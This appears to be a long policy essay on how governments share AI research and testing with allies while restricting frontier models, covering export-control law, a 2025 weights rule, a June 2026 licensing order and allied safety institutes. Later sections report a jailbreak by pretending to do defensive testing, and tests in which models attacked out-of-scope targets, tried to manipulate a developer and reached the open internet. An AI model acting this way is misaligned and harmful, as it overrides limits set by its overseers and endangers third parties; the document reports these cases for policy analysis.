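# Sharing AI research with allies while restricting the spread of frontier AI

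## What allies share and what governments restrict

Governments that host the leading AI developers, above all the United States, have two competing aims. They want allied countries to help test new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), defend computer networks and do AI safety research. They also want to keep frontier models, and the means of building them, away from rivals. The spread of AI capability to new holders is usually called diffusion. It can happen through chips, copies of a model, access to a model, people who change jobs or published papers.

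The two aims conflicted in the autumn of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has examined new American models before their release since its founding in 2023. It has no legal power to demand them and relies on the developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that US systems had to be secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to a set of US organisations. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph,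 reports that by 11 October the administration had reversed itself and developers could again give AISI early access.

The official had reason to worry. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it as a weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity*). But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so British testers have the same reason to want the model early. The September request was also much milder than a June 2026 order that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) reports that the order lasted 18 days.

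### What can pass between allies

An ally might ask for more than early access to a model. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) listed information on frontier risks and capabilities, good practice in evaluation, work on technical standards, and possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Those priorities do not include chips or model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. With hosted access, the user reaches the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

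| What the ally receives | What it can do with it | Can the sender take it back? | Help to a rival if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Check it and build on it | No | None that publication has not already given |
| Unpublished safety methods | Apply them to its own models | No | Small to large, since some also make models more capable |
| Test results | Learn what a model can do and prepare for it | No | Small for a score, larger for the test itself |
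| Incident and threat reports | Fix the flaw, watch for the same attack | No, but they go stale | Large until defenders fix the flaw |
| Hosted access | Use the model within the provider's limits | Yes, for future use | Moderate, until the provider notices |
| Weights | Run the model unobserved, retrain it, strip out its safeguards | No | Very large, for some months |
| Chips | Train or run any model | Rarely, though the sender can stop further supplies | Grows with the number of chips |
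| Staff | Learn skills that nobody has written down | The person, yes; the knowledge, no | Depends on the person |

Hosted access differs from other forms of sharing because the provider can monitor, reconfigure, limit or cut it off after the customer has begun to use it. The Chicago Policy Review essay contrasts this with the export of a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once delivered. The same essay says American control is weakest once technology or expertise has spread. Even with hosted access, a provider that cuts off a user cannot take back the answers the user already has. These might describe flaws in a piece of software, or the user might have collected thousands of them to train another model. That practice, known as distillation, copies some of the original model's abilities without touching its weights.

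Leaked model weights can't be recalled, because the thief can copy the file, but they lose value over time. In tests of hacking skill, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of freely available models for about half a year. The estimate is rough because the tests cover only one skill and a capable thief would keep training the stolen model.

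Safety methods and tests are the hardest items to classify as shareable or restricted, because they sound harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of states sharing them. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Tests of dangerous abilities often rely on elicitation, meaning techniques for getting the best possible performance from a model. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. An evaluator who shares an elicitation method may therefore be sharing a way to improve a model's performance. A precise score for a dangerous ability can also help anyone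 trying to build that ability measure their progress. A study of how AI might attack a country's power grid may need sensitive details of the grid.

Other material is much less dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues put tests for false or biased content in this group, along with general software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect. They were writing about cooperation between rivals, but their reasoning also applies to leaks, because a leak from an ally gives a rival the same material. One of their concerns, that a partner might plant a backdoor in jointly built systems, is smaller among allies.

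"Safety research" is too broad a category for deciding what to share, because it includes both governance protocols and working methods for getting a model to design cyberattacks.

### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

Two sets of US regulations govern most of these exchanges. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles, defence services and related technical data.

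*Part 734*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines the basic terms of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and sets out what they cover. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, so US law still applies when a laboratory in London forwards controlled source code to one in Paris. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

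An item that is "subject to the EAR" is covered by the regulations, but a licence is not always required. Other parts of the rules determine when one is needed, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

US export controls depend on a person's nationality and immigration status as well as on where goods are sent. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or certain protected individuals, so a Chinese citizen with a green card may see material that a British visitor on a work visa may not. For everyone else, the ITAR are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that they count every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residency. For example, a release to a British scientist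 who used to be an Iranian citizen is an export to Britain under the EAR, but to both Britain and Iran under the ITAR. The ITAR also cover services. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, performing a defence service for a foreign person is an export even if it takes place in the United States.

If an allied laboratory lawfully holds controlled American technology and shows it to an employee from a third country, that is a deemed re-export. BIS relaxes the rule for regular employees who are nationals only of countries on a list of close partners, provided the release takes place in those countries or in the United States. For other employees, the laboratory needs procedures against diversion and usually a further safeguard, such as a security clearance from the host government or screening for continuing ties to a second list of countries, which includes China. American companies face a similar problem.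 The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warned after the June order that multinational teams with access to a restricted model in the United States might not be free to share it with foreign colleagues, even those in the same office.

Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it stays end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and nobody deliberately stores it in a country on that second list. But giving someone the means to decrypt it requires permission if giving them the technology itself would.

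### What the rules leave free

These controls do not apply to most open work on AI safety. Under BIS rules, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once it is available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further, whether in a journal, in an open library, at a conference or on a public website. Some encryption software and files for making firearms are exceptions. A draft sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers also counts as published if its authors intend to make it public once accepted.

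A second exemption protects fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Like the first exemption, it depends on intention. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a paper meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Together, the two exemptions let an American and a British researcher develop a new way of detecting deception in models, discuss it by email and post the result without a licence.

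The limits of the exemptions matter more for alliances than their breadth. The exemptions cover information and not tangible items, according to the University of Arizona's *fundamental research exclusion*, so they do not apply to chips. They also cover only the results of research. Controlled technology that a company releases to researchers for fundamental research stays controlled, so a developer cannot hand over a restricted model on the ground that the testers will publish their findings. If a company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result is subject to the EAR from then on.

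Conditions on the project can also undo the exemption. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own confidential information, but a project loses the exemption if the sponsor has a general right to approve publication. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California tells its staff that a project also loses it by accepting citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. A project that admits only citizens of allied countries would therefore lose the exemption, even though a cautious government might prefer that restriction, while the same project would keep it if it were open to everyone.

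The controls don't restrict published research, but they still cover unreleased models, methods that developers keep to themselves, and the details of tests for weapons or hacking. These are roughly what an allied tester most wants.

### Catastrophic risk, and two separate questions

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance of harm so large that societies could not readily recover, such as millions of deaths or a lasting loss of people's power to govern themselves. Such harm could come about in four ways, and sharing research and restricting the spread of frontier AI affect each differently.

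The most familiar risk is that small groups of criminals or terrorists could use a model to do what once took a state's resources, such as making a pathogen or shutting down a network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention terrorists who have already tried to weaponise language models. Leaked weights make this misuse especially dangerous because users can run the model without going through a provider.

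Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a system that copies and improves itself without human approval, and argue that a state with a reliable way to prevent this could have good reason to share it. Withholding safety methods does the most damage with this type of risk, because a developer anywhere might lose control of a system that then causes harm everywhere.

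AI could also make conflict between states more likely or more destructive by enabling new weapons, by speeding up decisions until people can't check them, or by making one side fear that it will fall hopelessly behind. The American and Chinese leaders recognized part of this risk in November 2024, when they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

The last channel is concentration of power, in which a company, a faction or a government uses AI to gain control that nobody else can check or reverse. Mass surveillance and automated force are the obvious tools, and HSF Kramer describes a legal battle in which Anthropic has tried to keep the US Department of War from using its models for either. When fewer groups hold the strongest models, terrorists have fewer chances to get one, but those groups have more power.

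Whether a government can share and restrict at the same time is therefore a different question from whether doing so makes the world safer. The first depends on rules, security and trust, which determine whether an ally's testers can see a model early without giving rivals access to it. The second depends on the combined effect on all four channels. It applies most strongly to bloc-based safety cooperation, in which allies share safety research, tests and incident reports but exclude rivals. Such a bloc could keep every secret and still raise the danger if the excluded rival hurried to catch up and learned nothing about safety on the way. Badly drafted rules might delay allied testers by months but do little harm if the tests would not have changed what the developers did.

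The October reversal shows that Washington can let British testers in when it chooses to. That answers only part of the question of whether sharing research with allies is compatible with restricting the spread of frontier AI. Whether the access makes anyone safer depends on what AISI finds before a model's release and whether the developer acts on it.

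## Controls on model weights and on access to models

The United States has twice tried to control frontier models as well as the chips used to train them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on model weights that favoured 18 close allies and did not restrict hosted access. The Trump administration announced the end of the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models by letter, with no exception for allies.

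### The 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a computing budget before training starts. It saw no point in a lower threshold, since weaker models were already on servers around the world.

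BIS focused on weights because a model is useless without them and because even one leak, for example to a terrorist group, would be irreversible.

The rule left out open-weight models. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have a reason to steal them. Closed models would therefore have been released from control as open models overtook them. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, as the AI Security Institute's hacking tests suggest, each closed model would have stayed under control for roughly that long.

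The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- **Close allies.** In Europe, these were Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Elsewhere, they were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely.
- **Countries of concern.** Macau and the countries on an existing list that includes China and Russia. BIS would normally refuse a licence.
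- **Everyone else.** BIS would normally refuse a licence for weights here too, though these countries could buy limited numbers of advanced chips.

For weights, Poland and India faced the same presumption of refusal as China. The main difference was that a company from the first group could keep weights in a data centre in Poland or India, but not in China. Eligibility for the allied exception depended on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so the London office of a Lithuanian firm could not use it.

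An individual's nationality mattered much less. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries. An Indian engineer at a laboratory in California or London could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence.

The rule also applied to models that allies trained themselves. A foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and BIS wrote a new one for weights. A French company that trained a large enough closed model in France on advanced US-designed chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to an Indian company. It could still have let Indian customers use the model over a network, because the framework placed no new restrictions on hosted access. BIS presented hosted access as the way the rest of the world would keep benefiting from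 the strongest models.

The storage conditions applied even in the 18 allied countries. In a supplement to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required data centres to meet a demanding federal security standard, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify them every year. Operators had to keep weights on machines that no other organisation used and cap the rate at which data could leave through each connection. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. Operators also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern.

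Allies outside the first group, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members, objected at once, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two European Commission members argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The objections were about chips, which many European companies wanted to buy from the United States. Few of these companies had any prospect of receiving an American developer's weights.

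The Trump administration took up the allies' complaint and announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for allies was still in the federal code on 7 August 2026. It was the only detailed US scheme for sharing model weights with allies, and it had had no practical effect for more than a year.

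### Eighteen days in June 2026

The next attempt began with a voluntary scheme, which Trump set up by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which are organisations that the government allows to use an otherwise restricted model. Their early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed the government 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. HSF Kramer notes that the final order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

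Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. The company had two versions of its strongest model. Since April it had limited Mythos to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government users. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, essentially the same model with added safeguards. The US government and AISI had helped test those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that a person close to the company said the government had also approved the release.

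At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified transfers. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or deemed export of Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person wherever located. Read literally, that covered an American logging in from London as well as a Briton in California. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

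HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not pick out foreign users in that time because it identified customers by account rather than citizenship, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship.

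The staff restriction could have done even more damage if it had lasted. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 per cent and concludes that the order locked most engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons. But even if the order affected far fewer engineers, they would have included people Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

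Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that his department had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards adequate. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5, the version without the public safeguards, to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with those safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for another four days. This makes sense if Commerce trusted the listed users more than Fable's safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

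### The legal basis

The June letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

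Both powers depend on there being a controlled item and someone exporting it. Mayer Brown doubts that either condition was clearly met. The 2025 rule covered weights, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which Commerce had never before treated as controlled technology. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify that other item. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

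The second condition is harder still to meet. With hosted access, the user receives only text or other output. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer. In advisory opinions on cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote use is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

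The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The law firm Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law only to settle whether it exists.

Mayer Brown also offer a narrower reading, that BIS was worried about what the models produced. If a model writes working attack code for someone in another country, something dangerous does cross the border. This version of the government's position is the easiest to defend, but it would justify requiring a licence for attack code, and the letter required one for every answer the models gave, including a translation or a recipe.

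The worldwide scope was also new. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. The government could reply that the section addresses the risk of diversion through third countries. When BIS wrote the 2025 rule, it had already found that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and opening an account with an AI company is much easier than setting up a subsidiary.

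On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

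Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 in its work. It asked a federal court to set the order aside and block its enforcement, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The order was lifted on 30 June, which left the court with little to block. HSF Kramer mention no ruling, but their account ends with the lifting of the order. If the suit ends because the order no longer exists, the question of whether remote access is an export will remain unsettled, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

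### Trusted partners

The list attached to the 26 June letter was the first real test of the trusted-partner idea. Anthropic described the organisations on it as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major American firms and government agencies. On the same day, at the government's request but without a licensing order, OpenAI released its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

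The selection criteria were not public, and a British hospital group or Japanese grid operator that wanted to qualify in June had no office to apply to. The executive order provides for benchmarks to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", but HSF Kramer found after the June order that the government had released no definitions, standards or procedures. Graylin and Rosenwasser give 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the framework.

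Allied governments had access to the people responsible for the order. On 17 June, five days into it, Lutnick was with Trump at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains in France. The other six members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had all been in the first group under the 2025 rule, but the June order shut out their users. The exemptions that followed nine days later went to American organisations, so allied customers had to wait for the order to end.

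In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) propose that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. They point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. To help in a case like this, a guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the developer, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving these customers and could not.

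The practice of releasing models to selected American organisations continued after the June order ended, including with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Neither that release nor the brief hold on British testing in the autumn was based on a licence requirement. The June order gave developers good reason to agree to requests, so the voluntary scheme is less voluntary than its text suggests. An ally can therefore lose access without a formal decision that it could challenge.

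### The security case and the objections

The government had reason to worry about hosted access. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the attackers got past the safeguards by telling the model that it was doing defensive testing, then left it to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group used a commercial product, so it did not need to steal model weights. The June letter cited this kind of diversion to foreign intelligence.

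Models had also become much better at hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, in a simulated attack on a company, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. None of the models finished the attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. Mythos was stronger still. Anthropic had reported that a preview version found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

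Accounts differ on what prompted the order. According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced it to an American company that had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave access to Fable's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence for the more serious account.

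Graylin and Rosenwasser think withholding the model would not have denied a rival anything, because Chinese models already sit "at or near the frontier". Tests from the following month suggest otherwise, at least for hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's browser that runs web pages' code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

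The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results are a fair guide to what a successful jailbreak might unlock, but not to what an ordinary customer can do. In June 2026 the closed models still had capabilities worth keeping from an attacker, though their lead was shrinking.

The order's response to that danger was flawed. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures, but it complained that the order gave it no standard to meet. It believes that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop all new frontier releases. The letter did not specify how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall, or what repair would be enough. Anthropic could guess, but another developer preparing a release would have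 learned almost nothing from the letter about how to avoid a similar order.

The order was also poorly suited to stopping the kind of attacker that the 2025 campaign had revealed. A state hacking group that can pose as a security tester can also open an account through an American front. A nationality rule most reliably excludes people who give their nationality honestly, and many of them work for allied banks, hospitals and governments that need to find flaws in their own software. Some soon began looking for suppliers whose services Washington could not cut off.

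The best defence of a total ban is that it can be issued quickly. BIS had spent a year consulting other agencies on the 2025 rule. If officials believed on 12 June that anyone in the world could use Fable to attack a power grid, they could not wait to draft a careful list of friendly countries. That would justify a total ban for a few days, but it is harder to justify taking two weeks to issue the first exemptions and then leaving out every ally.

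### Why the order could not tell an ally from an adversary

The same department treated allies very differently in the 2025 rule and the June letters, though both dealt with the same kind of technology.

| | 2025 rule | 12 June 2026 letter | 26 June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of the largest closed models | Mythos and Fable, including use over a network | The same, with exemptions for Mythos 5 |
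| Company in one of the 18 allied countries | No licence if storage was secure | Licence needed | Licence needed unless on the list |
| Company in China | Licence normally refused | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Foreign staff of an American developer | Exempt | Licence needed | Exempt at Anthropic, for Mythos 5 |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | Licence needed | Free for listed organisations, for Mythos 5 |

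The most important choice was to use the category of "foreign person", which groups allies with all other non-Americans. BIS's own regulations already listed 18 close partners, and BIS could have used that list even though it was not being enforced. A one-sentence exemption for organisations based in those countries would have distinguished a British bank from a Chinese intelligence service, at least on paper.

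To apply such a sentence, Anthropic would have needed to know who its customers were, which is harder when the government controls access rather than weights. Transfers of weights are rare and take place between two known organisations, so lawyers can check the recipient beforehand. Hosted access involves hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never proved their nationality to the provider. The 2025 BIS rule depended mainly on where a company had its headquarters, which a provider can find out for its business customers, but the June letter depended on each user's nationality. A version of the letter that exempted verified organisations in allied countries and suspended anonymous accounts would have been less precise than a nationality check, but Anthropic could have applied it much sooner.

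The deadline removed even that possibility, because a company can turn off a model in 90 minutes but can't sort its customers that quickly. The 26 June letter shows that two weeks were enough to draw up a list of approved organisations, and the method was not limited to American ones. Commerce could have asked allied governments to name their own grid operators, banks and cyber defence agencies, and added them to the list.

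The letter also gave no sign of how Commerce would decide on applications. Under the 2025 rule, an applicant in an allied country could expect approval and one in China could expect refusal, but in June British and Chinese applicants had the same lack of guidance. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary export classification, so that all developers know which abilities cause concern. These thresholds would help developers plan, but they would not protect allies unless BIS also adopted a licensing policy that favoured them.

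Narrowing the control to dangerous uses would have been harder. Legion wanted Fable for legal work, which has no obvious connection with hacking, and Commerce could in principle have exempted such uses. But separating harmless uses from dangerous ones depended on Fable's safeguards, and the government believed that someone had found a way around them. Officials therefore had to decide which users to trust, and under the letter they had no way to include an ally.

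## Testing models and sharing safety research with allies

Britain's AISI, an allied user, recovered quickly from the June order. By late July 2026, it was running Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 without safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This is deeper access than a paying customer gets, but it depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as the autumn showed, of the White House.

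### How a government institute tests a model

Testing before release began as a promise at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where eight major developers agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that the institute had since had trouble getting access to some of them. The American institute, now CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements continue under updated memoranda of understanding, which usually have no legal force.

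Most of the tests give the model a question or a task and record what it does, so hosted access is enough and the weights can stay with the developer. Unlike a customer, an institute sees the model early, sometimes in an unfinished version. Anthropic, for example, gave the AI Security Institute pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which the testers used to see whether the models would sabotage AI safety research when asked to help with it. The developer can also switch off the outer safeguards for an institute, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A test with the classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers, so testers need them off to measure what an attacker could do after getting past them.

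The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes three levels of testing. The lightest uses automated question sets and tasks, graded by another model. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the scores suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two trying to get the model's best performance, inventing new attacks on its safeguards and reading individual successes and failures. The most intensive level takes several weeks, brings in outside specialists and can include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. The institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards.

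The developer gets the findings, including the particular attacks that beat its safeguards, and can repair those safeguards before launch. AISI doesn't certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that. A realistic test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a weapon has to start from what actual attackers know and want, and much of that information is secret. As a state body, AISI can use this information, which private testers lack. Each allied government that tests a model brings its own intelligence, which is one reason for a developer to want more than one government to test its model.

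The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results after a model's release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on 28 September, but the tests took place before OpenAI released the model. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking test and watched whether it would attack targets outside the test. The model attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Some attacks targeted the supply chain, meaning software that other people install and trust.

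AISI simulated everything in that study because testing can itself cause harm. In the July tests that included Mythos 5, it ran seven models through 122 attempts on two mock company networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 even tried to manipulate a real software developer. Sceptics of allied access could fairly cite this case, since every extra laboratory that runs an unfiltered model is another place where it can take unsanctioned actions. But the problem is not limited to foreign testers. Anthropic's own review, published in September, described four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

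### What the institutes give one another

Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to share information and develop tests together. That November they helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member, but the network is wider than the group of allies that the United States trusts with frontier models. Kenya and Singapore, for instance, were outside the first group under the 2025 rule on model weights.

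At the network's first meeting, members committed to share research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, examines how the British and American institutes should use that discretion. She would share lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident by default. She would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts, early research and results for models already on the market. She would keep pre-release results, access to unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies out of the network, though a government might still share them with one trusted ally.

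Thurnherr's reasons go beyond leaks to rival states. An institute that can't compel a developer to cooperate depends on the developer's trust. If it passes an unreleased model's scores to nine other governments, and a commercial competitor learns of them, the developer may stop cooperating. So a government may be unable to share what a company has told it, even with an ally it trusts completely. Thurnherr also thinks too much sharing harms the science, since institutes that all use the same methods will all miss the same things.

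Canada's institute is somewhat more willing to share detailed methods within the network than Thurnherr, who put them in her uncertain category. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED) in July 2026, makes different recommendations for three audiences. The public should get the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings and the margin of error, but not question sets about weapons or working ways around safeguards. Developers should get the vulnerabilities in detail. Governments in the network may also securely receive methods for getting around safeguards, provided someone has thought through what a recipient could infer from them. The disagreement is over whether ten governments are a small enough group to keep a secret, which is still untested because the network's joint work has exposed so little.

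Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have carried out three joint exercises, mostly to learn how to test. In the first, in November 2024, they tested one model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared how differences in method changed the results. The network's published findings cover the procedure, not the model. The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and use tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. The EU's AI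 Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

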